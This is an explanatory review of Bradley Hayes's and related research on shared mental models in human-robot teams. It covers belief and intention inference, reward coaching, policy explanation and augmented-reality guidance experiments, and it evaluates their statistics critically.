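# Bradley Hayes on shared mental models between robots and human teammates

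## Why Hayes thinks human-robot teams need shared mental models

Human-robot teaming is the area of robotics that studies people and robots doing a job together, such as assembling a product or searching a disaster site. Researchers in the area borrow heavily from psychology, and one of the main ideas they have taken is the mental model, a person's or robot's internal picture of how something works, used to explain and predict it.

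Bradley Hayes is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder. According to the university's *Bradley Hayes* page, he spent eight years at Yale and MIT working on algorithms for human-robot interaction before joining its faculty. He directs the Collaborative AI and Robotics Lab, which builds robots, software and decision-support tools intended to let a person and a machine achieve more together than either could alone.

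### The argument

*Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Hayes supervised, divides robots into those that run on their own, like robot vacuum cleaners, and those that a person controls remotely, like bomb-disposal machines. Robots on their own often struggle with loosely defined jobs and can fail badly in situations outside their training. Remote control takes a lot of labor and communication, so it is hard to scale up. People and robots are good at different things, and a mixed team could in principle outperform both. Hayes made a similar argument in a Robohub podcast interview, *Using Natural Language in Human-Robot Collaboration with Brad Hayes* (Nash, 2019). He said that collaboration is sometimes preferable to full autonomy, and that shared models matter if people are to adopt such systems.

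A human-robot team is useful only if its members coordinate. In *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020) write that people coordinate by keeping track of what their teammates are likely to do or need and acting on that prediction. Robots lack this intuition, they write, so a robot needs an explicit mathematical approximation of a teammate's mental state to plan with. Factories have mostly avoided the problem by keeping industrial robots in separate sections of the floor, which is safe and simple but limits the robots to rigid, repetitive work.

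Teammates also need shared mental models to avoid errors. If two teammates come to understand the job differently, each can keep acting sensibly according to their own understanding, with no reason to check for a mismatch. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, warn that mismatched expectations can lead to catastrophic failures. A robot therefore has to look for mismatches and repair them by communicating, which is difficult because the robot plans with numbers and the person thinks in words and pictures.

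Even if teammates need to coordinate, the robot may not need to model anyone. A robot that always did the same thing would be easy to predict, and the person could do all the adapting. One of the experiments below is relevant to whether people are content with such a teammate.

### Definitions, and a building on fire

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality and uses it to predict events. Teammates have a *shared* mental model when their individual models are compatible, so that they expect the same things of the task and of each other. These models need not be identical. In a team of specialists, nobody needs to know everything, as long as each member's expectations fit what the others will do.

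Hayes and his coauthors sort a robot's models of people by depth. A *first-order model* is the robot's estimate of what a person believes, wants and will do. A *second-order model* is its estimate of what the person believes about the robot.

Tabrez and colleagues describe a robot that guides people out of a building in an emergency. It can block the way into a dangerous corridor, or it can announce "fire in next hallway" and let people choose another route. Now suppose an evacuee heads for the usual exit, unaware that the fire has reached it. A good first-order model would reveal this mismatch about the task. Or suppose the evacuee assumes that the robot is checking the side rooms for stragglers, while the robot's plan leaves those rooms to the evacuee. Because of this mismatch about roles, nobody checks the rooms. Finally, suppose the robot rolls across a corridor to close it off, but the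 evacuee misreads its intention, takes it for a broken-down machine, squeezes past and walks into the smoke. To foresee this, the robot would need a second-order model, since the mistaken belief is about the robot.

The group's formal version uses a *Markov decision process*, which describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards. In the building, a state might record where the evacuee stands and which corridors are burning, and an action might be a move to the next junction. The *reward function* scores each outcome, with a high score for reaching the street and a very low one for entering smoke. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, and the optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

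Luebbers and colleagues compare two policies the person could follow. The first, π*, is optimal according to the robot's model of the task, and the robot bases its recommendations on it. The second, π̂*, is optimal according to the person's own reward function and picture of the world. The two teammates have a shared mental model when π̂* = π*, meaning that the policy the person would follow is the one the robot recommends. This rarely lasts, because π* changes as the robot's sensors bring in new readings, while the person keeps acting on old information.

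### Does alignment help?

The oldest evidence comes from all-human teams. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately filled in grids comparing concepts two at a time, and an algorithm scored how similar the partners' answers were. Pairs with more similar models of the task performed better, as did pairs with more similar models of the team. How the partners worked together accounted for the entire benefit, as one would expect if shared models help by making coordination easier. But the finding is a correlation, and a pair of quick learners might form similar models and also fly well without the first causing the second.

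Field evidence also supports this view. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a literature review by Andrews and colleagues (2022), cites Lim and Klein's (2006) study of 71 military combat teams. Lim and Klein found that similar models of both the task and the teamwork predicted performance, as did accurate models.

Researchers studying human-robot teams wanted to measure the teamwork itself as well as its output. Many use *fluency*, which is how smoothly teammates coordinate the timing of their actions. Tabrez and colleagues list its common objective measures: the time the person and the robot each spend idle, the fraction of time both are working, and the delay between one finishing a step and the other starting the next. Researchers also use questionnaires to ask people how fluent the work felt.

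Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, proposed early forms of these measures to explain a puzzling result. In their simulated factory, a person brought cart parts to a workbench and a robot fetched the tools to join them. One version of the robot reacted only to what was on the bench. The other counted how often each state of the bench had led to each tool, calculated the expected time for fetching a tool early, putting one back or waiting, and chose the option with the lowest. Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people to build ten carts each and had usable performance data from 27.

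People who worked with the anticipating robot rated its contribution to fluency at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the reactive robot. They rated its commitment to the team's success at 5.0, against 2.8. The average time to build a cart did not differ significantly between the groups, but person and robot were both moving for 32% of the time with the anticipating robot and 23% with the reactive one. The total wait per cart between the person putting a part down and the robot applying a tool was about 10 seconds instead of 15. The person's idle time was about the same in both groups.

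In this experiment, participants' fastest carts were significantly faster with the anticipating robot, and the average leaned in the same direction (p < 0.1). Tabrez and colleagues somewhat oversimplify this in their 2020 survey, which says that anticipation did not improve efficiency and cites the experiment as proof that fluency is distinct from efficiency. Hoffman and Breazeal suspected that ten carts were too few. Several participants kept changing their building order, some to find out what the robot was doing, which gave it no steady pattern to learn. In *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* (2008), Hoffman and Breazeal tested a different anticipation method and found gains in both efficiency and fluency. The safer reading of the 2007 result is that people can feel a team becoming more fluent before the improvement shows in its average speed.

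The participants' comments are also relevant to whether it is enough for a robot to be predictable. Some who worked with the reactive robot praised it as responsive and predictable. Many more complained, without being prompted, that it failed to anticipate them, and several described it as a tool rather than a teammate.

*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) compared the robot's model with the person's, which the earlier study did not do for either of its robots. It used a method from the training of human teams, in which members swap jobs to learn what the others need. In the task, the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled as soon as it was placed. The robot's model was a Markov decision process in which the policy represented its own role and the transition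 probabilities represented what the person would do next.

Each person trained with a robot in a virtual environment. In one phase the person placed and the robot drilled, and the robot updated its transition probabilities from what it observed. Then they swapped roles, and the robot raised the reward for each drilling action the person chose, so that its policy moved toward the person's preference. People in a comparison group never swapped roles with the robot. Instead, they graded each of its actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned from the grades. Nikolaidis and Shah assigned 36 people to the two groups at random, and deliberately started every robot with a policy that clashed with its partner's preference. After training, each person marked which drilling action they wanted at each stage, and the similarity score was the share of the drilling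 actions on which person and robot agreed. Everyone then did the job with a real industrial robot.

| Average result | Swapped roles | Graded the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of models (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Person and robot moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie [the robot] to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

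All of these differences were statistically significant. Simultaneous motion rose by 71%. Nikolaidis and Shah also reported that the person's idle time fell by 41%, but their own averages show a fall of 29%. The 41% is how much longer the comparison group idled. The fluency figures cover only the 20 of 36 participants who preferred the same way of working, because preference affects idle time. Nikolaidis and Shah did not assess how long the task took.

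This experiment supports Hayes most directly among the early robot experiments, since the same training raised both similarity and fluency. But it does not show that similarity caused the greater fluency. When they swap roles, the person shows the robot what to do, which conveys more than a grade does, and also practices the robot's job. Either could make the work smoother.

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested a different kind of sharing. Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual-reality spacecraft and marked landmarks on a map as a rover reported them, while two simulated robots repaired damaged fuel tubes. For half the participants, the robots shared one knowledge base. For the rest, each robot had its own and learned what the other was doing only if the participant told it.

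Teams with the common knowledge base mapped landmarks more accurately than teams without it (81% vs. 63%), repaired more of the damaged tubes (54% vs. 35%), and kept going longer (689 vs. 516 seconds). Repairs were not significantly faster, and participants' ratings of their workload and situational awareness did not change.

The two robots in this experiment shared a model that did not include the human's beliefs. Gervits and colleagues suggest that better answers from the robots also brought the human's mental model closer to theirs, but they did not measure this. The sample was also small, with 26 people left after they excluded ten of the 36 they recruited. Eight of the ten were excluded for very short runs or a zero on the map task, and the main score combines run length and map accuracy. The study is therefore reasonable evidence for connecting robots to each other, but little evidence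 about aligning a robot with a person.

Artificial settings remain a concern in more recent work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 review, lists oversimplified simulation platforms, unrepresentative samples and poor real-world applicability among the limitations of studies on shared mental models.

### The measurement problem

A more basic difficulty, according to Andrews and colleagues, is that psychologists, roboticists and engineers study much the same thing under different names, and some confuse a lasting model of how a system works with a passing awareness of its current state. The field also lacks good measures. Many experiments that claim to be about shared mental models never measure one; the experimenters introduce something that should produce a shared model and assume that it did. Andrews and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which Bolstad and Endsley treated a shared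 display as equivalent to a shared model of the task.

Hayes's own survey is open to this complaint. Tabrez and colleagues cite three works for the link between similar models and team performance: Mathieu's flight-simulation study, the Bolstad and Endsley experiment, and a 1974 essay by Marvin Minsky on how to represent knowledge. Minsky's essay is theoretical and reports no data on teams.

Shared mental models are also hard to measure in human teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled the research on human teams to ask how shared mental models should be measured, and described measurement as that field's persistent problem. A questionnaire covers only what the researcher thought to ask, and answering it can change what people pay attention to.

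The formal definition from Hayes's group addresses the complaint about terms by replacing a vague likeness between two minds with a condition that a computer can check. It also fits a view that Andrews and colleagues attribute to most authors, that researchers should measure mental models by the expectations they produce rather than by their underlying representation. The group can also measure a mismatch by how much the two expected rewards and the two expected paths differ, and it uses the result to decide when the robot should explain itself.

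But the definition is narrower than the phrase "shared mental model" suggests, because both policies describe only what the person should do. In the burning building, an evacuee could follow the recommended route exactly while wrongly believing that the robot was checking the side rooms. The policies would match even though the evacuee misunderstood the robot's role. Matching policies can also both be wrong, for example if the robot's sensors miss a fire and the evacuee trusts the robot.

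The robot cannot observe π̂*, which is the harder problem. Nikolaidis and Shah asked people what they wanted the robot to do, but Luebbers and colleagues had to estimate the person's policy during the task. They assumed that the person still intended to follow the last recommendation received. Their system therefore computes mismatch as the difference between the robot's new and old advice. If the person never believed the old advice, or has since seen something the robot has not, their plan could differ greatly from the robot's without the system detecting a mismatch.

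## How a robot estimates what a teammate believes and intends

A robot cannot directly observe what a teammate believes or intends, so most methods infer it from what the person does. They assume that people act roughly rationally, choosing actions that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. The robot then estimates which beliefs and goals would make the observed actions likely.

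### Working backwards from behavior

Roboticists often define "roughly rationally" using the noisy rational model. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward the person expects after taking it. The person is therefore more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

Some invented numbers can illustrate this for the evacuee in the burning building. If the evacuee thinks the usual exit is clear, that exit is worth 2 points more to them than the back staircase, and the model gives them an 88% chance of heading for it. If they know about the fire, it is worth 2 points less, and the chance is 12%. If the robot considered both beliefs equally likely before it saw the evacuee turn toward the usual exit, it should now be 88% sure that they do not know about the fire.

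That last step uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible an explanation was beforehand by how well it predicts what happened. Bayesian inverse planning applies the rule on a larger scale. As Tabrez and colleagues explain in their 2020 survey, the robot models how a rational planner would act under different beliefs and goals, then inverts that model to get the probability of each belief and goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related method, searches for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for a good policy.

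### How RARE estimates what a person knows

Hayes's group applied this reasoning to teammates who misunderstand a task. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) introduced a framework called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE). The robot estimates which parts of the reward function a person is missing, so that it can tell them about the gap that most hurts their performance.

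In one example, a small grid has a reward of +10 for entering the top left cell and +100 for entering the top right. For each reward, the robot keeps a yes-or-no feature recording whether the person knows about it. The two features give four candidates for what the person knows about: both rewards, only the +10, only the +100, or neither.

The robot builds a hidden Markov model for each candidate. Such a model describes a process whose states an observer cannot see directly but which produces visible signs with known probabilities. To build it, the robot trains a policy on the candidate's reward function and calculates how likely someone following that policy is to make each move. It can then calculate the likelihood of the whole path it has observed. Someone who walks past the route to the +100 reward and heads for the +10 probably does not know about the larger one.

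Suppose the robot sees a person take three steps. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if the person knows only about the +10 and 0.1 if the person knows about both. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. The likelihood of the path is 0.8³ = 0.512 in the first case and 0.1³ = 0.001 in the second. If these are the only two candidates and they start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 0.512/0.513, or 0.998.

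Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes proposed a different score. They raise e to the power of each likelihood and divide by the sum, an operation called a softmax. That gives e^0.512/(e^0.512 + e^0.001), or about 0.625. The gap between the two methods widens as the robot sees more steps of the same kind:

| Steps observed | Likelihood, knows only the +10 | Likelihood, knows both | Bayes' rule | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
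| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 10⁻¹⁰ | above 0.999 | 0.527 |

The softmax moves toward an even split because the likelihood of any long path is tiny, and e raised to a tiny number is close to 1. Tabrez and colleagues describe their estimate as proportional to the likelihood, but their formula doesn't make it so. The formula still ranks the candidates correctly. However, the robot also has to decide whether a gap in someone's knowledge is worth an interruption, which depends on how certain the estimate is. The robot's confidence may still grow as it combines successive observations, though each one carries less information than it should. Applying the softmax to the logarithms of the likelihoods would fix this, since with equal starting odds that is the same as Bayes' rule.

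Other limits are harder to fix. A reward function with *n* parts gives 2^n candidates, and each needs its own trained policy. In the group's experiment, a color-based version of Sudoku, the reward function had three parts and so at most eight candidates, but twenty parts would give more than a million. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that the method easily becomes intractable, and suggest assuming in advance that people know certain things or considering only some of the candidates.

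Every candidate for the teammate's reward function is also the true function with pieces missing. No candidate can therefore describe someone who has added a reward that doesn't exist, such as an evacuee who heads for the roof because they imagine a helicopter is coming. The method assumes the robot has the complete and correct reward function. This assumption is reasonable for a puzzle whose solutions the robot has already worked out, but much less reasonable for a fire evacuation.

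Finally, RARE attributes every mistake to missing knowledge of the rewards. A person may know about the +100 but fail to plan far enough ahead to reach it, or wrongly think that a wall is in the way. In either case, the robot would conclude that they didn't know about the +100 and tell them about it. Tabrez and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2018 method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which could explain the same mistake differently. That method assumes that the person's goal is known and attributes mistakes to a wrong idea of how the world responds to actions.

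### The same behavior fits many minds

More data does not solve this problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modeled a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that even an observer who knew the person's entire policy, and could therefore predict every action, could not tell what the person wanted, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy.

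Someone who walks toward a fire exit may be a good planner who wants to get out. They may want to stay but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would help. Or they may want nothing and walk that way regardless. All three explanations fit everything the person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A planner that ignores rewards and just outputs the observed policy is about as simple as any explanation can be. Flipping the signs of a sensible reward function and its planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human bias would be long, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

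An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people want or how rational they are, which observation cannot supply. RARE can produce an answer because it makes strong assumptions of this kind. It assumes that the person plans rationally and considers only reward functions made from pieces of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less worrying for a team than for a robot learning human values from scratch, since teammates usually share a goal and the robot knows most of the task. But even a confident estimate can be wrong if the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong.

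Researchers have tried more realistic assumptions about people. The 2020 survey describes models of people with limited memory and of people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Another option is to collect information that people's behavior doesn't reveal. For *Socratic* (2025), an AI system that coaches teams, 40 people worked with a robot teammate on two tasks and labeled their own intentions as they worked, such as which box they planned to pick up next. The system could then learn how people's intentions change and lead to actions, without assuming that people plan well. Collecting the labels takes a lot of effort, though, and they have to be honest and accurate.

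Hayes's group has also had robots ask people about their preferences. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot shows a person two possible routes and asks which they prefer. It keeps a range of guesses about how much the person cares about things like distance and terrain, plans the best route under each of several guesses, and shows the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. It can also set the question in a hypothetical environment, such as one where a path is gravel instead of grass, if that would make the question more informative.

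The group tested this on 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. With the group's method, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for moving a cup across a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. The better of the two comparison methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the tabletop task was not statistically significant. The "true" rewards came from instructions, such as to avoid passing over electronics, so the study shows that the robot can recover a preference someone has been given, and real preferences are probably messier. The robot still needs assumptions when it asks questions, because it interprets the answers with the noisy rational model.

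*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) raises a more radical objection. It criticizes the idea that hidden mental states cause behavior and that understanding someone means inferring those states from outside. In the view it criticizes, the robot is an uninvolved observer that can get everything it needs from the behavior and its context. The criticism applies fairly well to RARE's estimation step, but less to methods in which the robot asks a question or changes the situation to find out more.

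### Predicting what a person is about to do

Intentions are easier to estimate than beliefs, because the person soon reveals whether the guess was right. The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes methods for inferring intentions as more mature than those for inferring beliefs or shared information. In one system it covers, a robot combines the directions of a person's head and hand with the hand's movement to predict which object they will reach for, then changes its own plan to stay out of the way.

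Early in a movement, a person's goal is hard to predict because several goals fit the same path. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers, Roncone and Hayes, 2024) addresses this by rearranging the workspace. One of the paper's predictors calculates how large a detour the person would be making if they were heading for a given goal. It adds the cost of their path so far to the lowest cost of finishing, then subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start. The goal's probability is proportional to e^(−detour). If two cubes sit side by side, a hand moving toward them is making no detour for either, so the robot can only guess. With a barrier between the cubes, the hand has to commit to one side much sooner.

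The group's algorithm searches for layouts in which this happens early. It scores a layout by how far the correct goal's probability exceeds that of its nearest rival, and subtracts more points for wrong predictions the later they occur in the movement. It then makes small changes to the best layouts found so far by moving objects or adding "virtual obstacles", which the person sees through an augmented reality headset as barriers on the table.

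In an online experiment, 20 people played a one-player version of the cooking game Overcooked in four kitchens. Prediction accuracy in the kitchen designed for predictability was significantly higher than or comparable to the best of the others at every stage except when the robot had seen 30% of a movement. The algorithm traded accuracy at that point for accuracy later because its scoring penalized later mistakes more heavily.

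In a second experiment, 12 people placed cubes on a table alongside a robot arm. The robot waited until it was confident which cube the person wanted, then took a different one. Moving the cubes and adding barriers gave significantly better predictions than sorting the cubes by color and shape when the robot had seen less than half of the reach. The predictor also needed less data, reaching about 90% accuracy with half of the training examples.

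Both experiments measured prediction, so they do not show that the teams worked faster. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues also leave open whether the barriers make the work more mentally tiring, and whether people would keep moving predictably if the barriers were removed after some practice. The method only works where someone can rearrange things before work starts, which rules out most emergencies.

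In more recent work, the robot estimates a person's intentions during the task itself. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot takes turns with a person and acts at critical decision points in ways that lead them to reveal their goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) combines a large language model with a separate module that estimates the person's goal. In a small pilot, people's trust in the robot afterwards averaged 84.9 with the module and 81.1 without it, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the language model. The module updated its estimate only twice per task, which gave it little chance to help.

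### Beliefs inferred from what a person could have seen

A robot can also estimate a person's beliefs from what they should have seen, without interpreting their choices. It can work this out if it knows where the person was standing and which way they were facing. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tested this approach in a two-player version of Overcooked in which both the person and the robot saw only part of the kitchen. The robot kept its own record of where everything was and a second record to represent the person's beliefs, which it updated only with objects in the person's field of view.

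An error in the robot's own beliefs can carry over into its estimate of what the player believes. In one example, the player put a plate on a counter out of the robot's sight. The robot still believed that the player was holding the plate, and that the player thought so too.

Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people to play a game and analyzed data from 30 of them. Every 30 seconds the game paused and the player answered two questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. Average agreement between the robot's predictions and the players' answers ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the kitchen. Restricting the robot's view did not significantly reduce agreement. GPT-4, reasoning over the same record, predicted the answers about as well as handwritten rules did.

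These results are weaker than they look, because the predicted beliefs agreed with people's answers almost exactly as well as the true state of the kitchen did. A robot that assumed the player knew everything would have scored about the same. Kolb and Feigh explain that players usually saw important changes quickly but did not always seem to remember them. The game therefore produced few of the false beliefs the method is meant to detect, and many lapses of attention or memory that the method cannot represent.

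*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) moved the method to a simulated 3D house, in a scenario designed to give the person many false beliefs. A person leaves a tidy house, someone moves most of the objects, and the person walks through it again with a robot following. The robot detects objects with its camera, estimates the person's route between sightings, and checks which objects would have been in view. On average, its estimate of where the person thought an object was missed by about 0.36 meters, much less than the person's own error about the real locations. Giving the robot perfect information about objects, body position and route made almost no difference.

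However, the person in these tests was simulated, and noticed everything in view, forgot nothing and matched objects to memories in the same way as the robot. The experiment shows that the robot can work out the geometry of what a person can see, but it leaves out the human lapses that caused problems in the 2024 study. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but say that nobody has yet collected data on what real people notice in a realistic home or workplace.

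They also demonstrated a use for the estimates. The robot listed the objects whose location the person had wrong, and a language model was asked to pick out those relevant to an activity such as cooking. With the most cautious prompt, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had newer language models track teammates' mental models from dialogue and found systematic errors when the task required spatial reasoning.

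The best recent evidence from real people with false beliefs comes from *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025). In this online study, 110 people saw where two toys lay in a simulated room. Fog then covered the room, the toys swapped places, and a robot asked whether to pick up the object on the left or the one on the right first. The robot's model updated its estimate of the person's beliefs from what they could observe, and inferred beliefs and desires together. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a robot taking account of both was more transparent and reduced misunderstandings. But that robot also told people that someone had moved the toys and asked what they wanted, while a robot that ignored both just announced that it was picking up the object, so much of the benefit could have come from the better message.

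### What the person thinks of the robot

All these methods produce first-order models. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer a second-order model from how people move. A person who thinks a robot arm will stay where it is walks closer to it than one who thinks it might swing around.

Their method extends the noisy rational model by making the value of each step depend on both the person's goal and how they expect the robot to behave. For each possible expectation, the robot calculates how likely each of the person's steps would be, multiplies these probabilities together and applies Bayes' rule.

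Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. Before each set of trials, participants learned which kind of robot they would face and had to predict its next move correctly. Brooks and Szafir tuned the model on data from ten participants and tested it on data from the other 92.

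The method identified the right expectation 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The right answer was among its top two choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most errors, it confused the robot that stood still with the one that had a fixed destination, both safe to pass closely, or the random robot with the chaser, both risky. Taking people's expectations into account did not clearly improve the robot's guesses about their goals.

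This is modest evidence that people's movement reveals something about how they see a robot, mainly whether they feel safe. In the burning building, a robot blocking a corridor might detect that an evacuee thinks it is safe to squeeze past, but not whether the evacuee thinks the robot is broken or just parked. That could be enough for the robot to call out a warning, but not to correct the evacuee's particular mistake.

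The experiment also ensured that everyone's beliefs about the robot were correct, so it could not test whether the method catches a mistaken belief. The calculation assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed while they walk past. Brooks and Szafir suggest combining the calculation with a model of what the person has seen the robot do. The robot would first predict how the person's beliefs should have changed, then check that prediction against their actions.

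## How a robot shows its plans and explains its recommendations

People also need to understand what their robot teammates are doing. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, warn that reading a robot's control code may reveal little, especially when the policy comes from statistical methods. Their system lets a robot answer questions about its policy in words.

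### Answering questions about a policy

The system answers three kinds of questions: when the robot does something, what it does in a given situation, and why it didn't do something. It builds its answers from *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about a situation, each paired with a phrase such as "in the central hallway".

The system answers each question by identifying a set of states. If an evacuee in the burning building asks when the robot blocks a corridor, the system collects every state in which the robot's policy is to block one. If the evacuee asks what the robot does near smoke, the system collects the states where "near smoke" is true and looks up the policy's actions in those states. To explain why the robot didn't block a corridor, the system describes the current situation and the situations in which the robot would have blocked that corridor.

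The system looks for the shortest combination of predicates that covers all the chosen states and no others, because a list of states would be useless to the evacuee. Suppose the robot has three predicates, "in the central hallway", "near smoke" and "low on battery". It writes each state as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it blocks the corridor in states 010, 011, 110 and 111. States 010 and 011 differ only in the battery, so the system merges them into 01-, where the dash means the battery doesn't matter. It also merges 110 and 111 into 11-. Those two results differ only in the hallway, so the system merges them into -1-, and the robot can answer, "I block the corridor when I am near smoke." If several descriptions remain after merging, the system picks the fewest that together cover every chosen state and joins them with "or".

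This procedure, called the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, finds a shortest description but can be very slow. A merged description can mark each predicate as yes, no or irrelevant, so *n* predicates allow 3^n combinations. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to 3^n/ln n, which is about 26,000 for ten predicates and 1.2 billion for twenty. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes later developed a faster method that produces approximate descriptions (*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, 2021).

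Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on controllers built from conditional logic and on others trained by reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks. The predicates limit how accurate its answers can be. If the robot acts differently in two states where every predicate has the same value, no exact description of its behavior exists. The answers also describe when the robot acts, but may not explain why. The evacuee learns that the robot blocks corridors near smoke, but not that it does so to keep people out of danger.

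Researchers still use the exact method. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) extended it to teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. The order of events in these teams is often unclear, so their explanations distinguish what must happen before a task from what may need to happen. They keep the calculation manageable by choosing the predicates relevant to each question in advance. In their user studies, the explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the robots' behavior.

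An evacuee who doesn't suspect a misunderstanding won't ask, so Hayes's group went on to build systems that offer information unprompted.

### Arrows and heatmaps

A robot gives *prescriptive guidance* when it tells a person what to do, such as "take the back staircase". It gives *descriptive guidance* when it describes the situation, such as "fire in next hallway", and lets the person decide what to do. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes compared the two in 2022 using a system called MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions), which Luebbers describes in detail in the 2024 thesis.

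In their experiment, a person and a simulated drone searched for four mines hidden among 45 virtual cardboard boxes. The person walked around a real room wearing an augmented reality headset that displayed the boxes on the floor. Only the person could defuse mines. The drone flew over three boxes for each move the person made and checked each box with an unreliable sensor.

MARS keeps a map of the probability that each box holds a mine and uses it to plan for both teammates. It updates the map with Bayes' rule after every reading. The sensor missed 1% of mines and gave a false alarm at 10% of empty boxes. If the mines are equally likely to be anywhere, each box starts at 4/45, or about 9%. One alarm raises that to 49%, and a second raises it to 91%. A reading with no alarm lowers it from 9% to 0.1%.

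The drone and the person each have their own Markov decision process. The drone's reward for visiting a box that has probability *p* of holding a mine includes the term 0.5 − |0.5 − *p*|, which is highest at *p* = 0.5, so the drone heads for the boxes whose contents are most uncertain. Another term rewards it for keeping its distance from the person, which spreads out the search. The person's reward function favors moving toward likely mines and defusing them, and penalizes leaving a mine without defusing it. MARS solves both processes again every turn and uses the person's to recommend a route.

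The headset could show this route as arrows leading to a pin on the next box to defuse. It could also show the probability map as a heatmap, colored from dark purple for unlikely boxes to bright yellow for likely ones. Each of the 19 participants played one round with the arrows, one with the heatmap and one with both.

| Average result | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
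| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Trust (rank, 3 = most trusted) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Mental load (rank, 3 = highest) | 2.63 | 2.24 | 2.32 |
| Moves that matched the recommendation | 83% | n/a | 78% |

People finished significantly faster with both displays together than with the heatmap alone, and made each move significantly faster with arrows than with the heatmap. They trusted the heatmap and the combination significantly more than the arrows. Workload did not differ significantly between any two displays, though the averages went against the group's expectation that arrows would make the task less demanding.

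Everyone played with both displays together in the last round, after two rounds of practice, so the shorter time with both could come partly from experience. The comparison between arrows and the heatmap is more reliable because the group varied which came first.

The evidence that the heatmap made people more independent is also weak. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, 2022) lists greater independence as a confirmed finding, but the difference between following 83% and 78% of recommendations was not significant. It was still just short of significance (p = 0.056) when the researchers ignored extra attempts to defuse boxes. The outcomes of people's departures from the route offer a better hint. People who departed from it more tended to need more moves when they saw only arrows, but there was no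 significant relationship when they saw both displays. This might mean that people who could see the probabilities chose better moments to depart.

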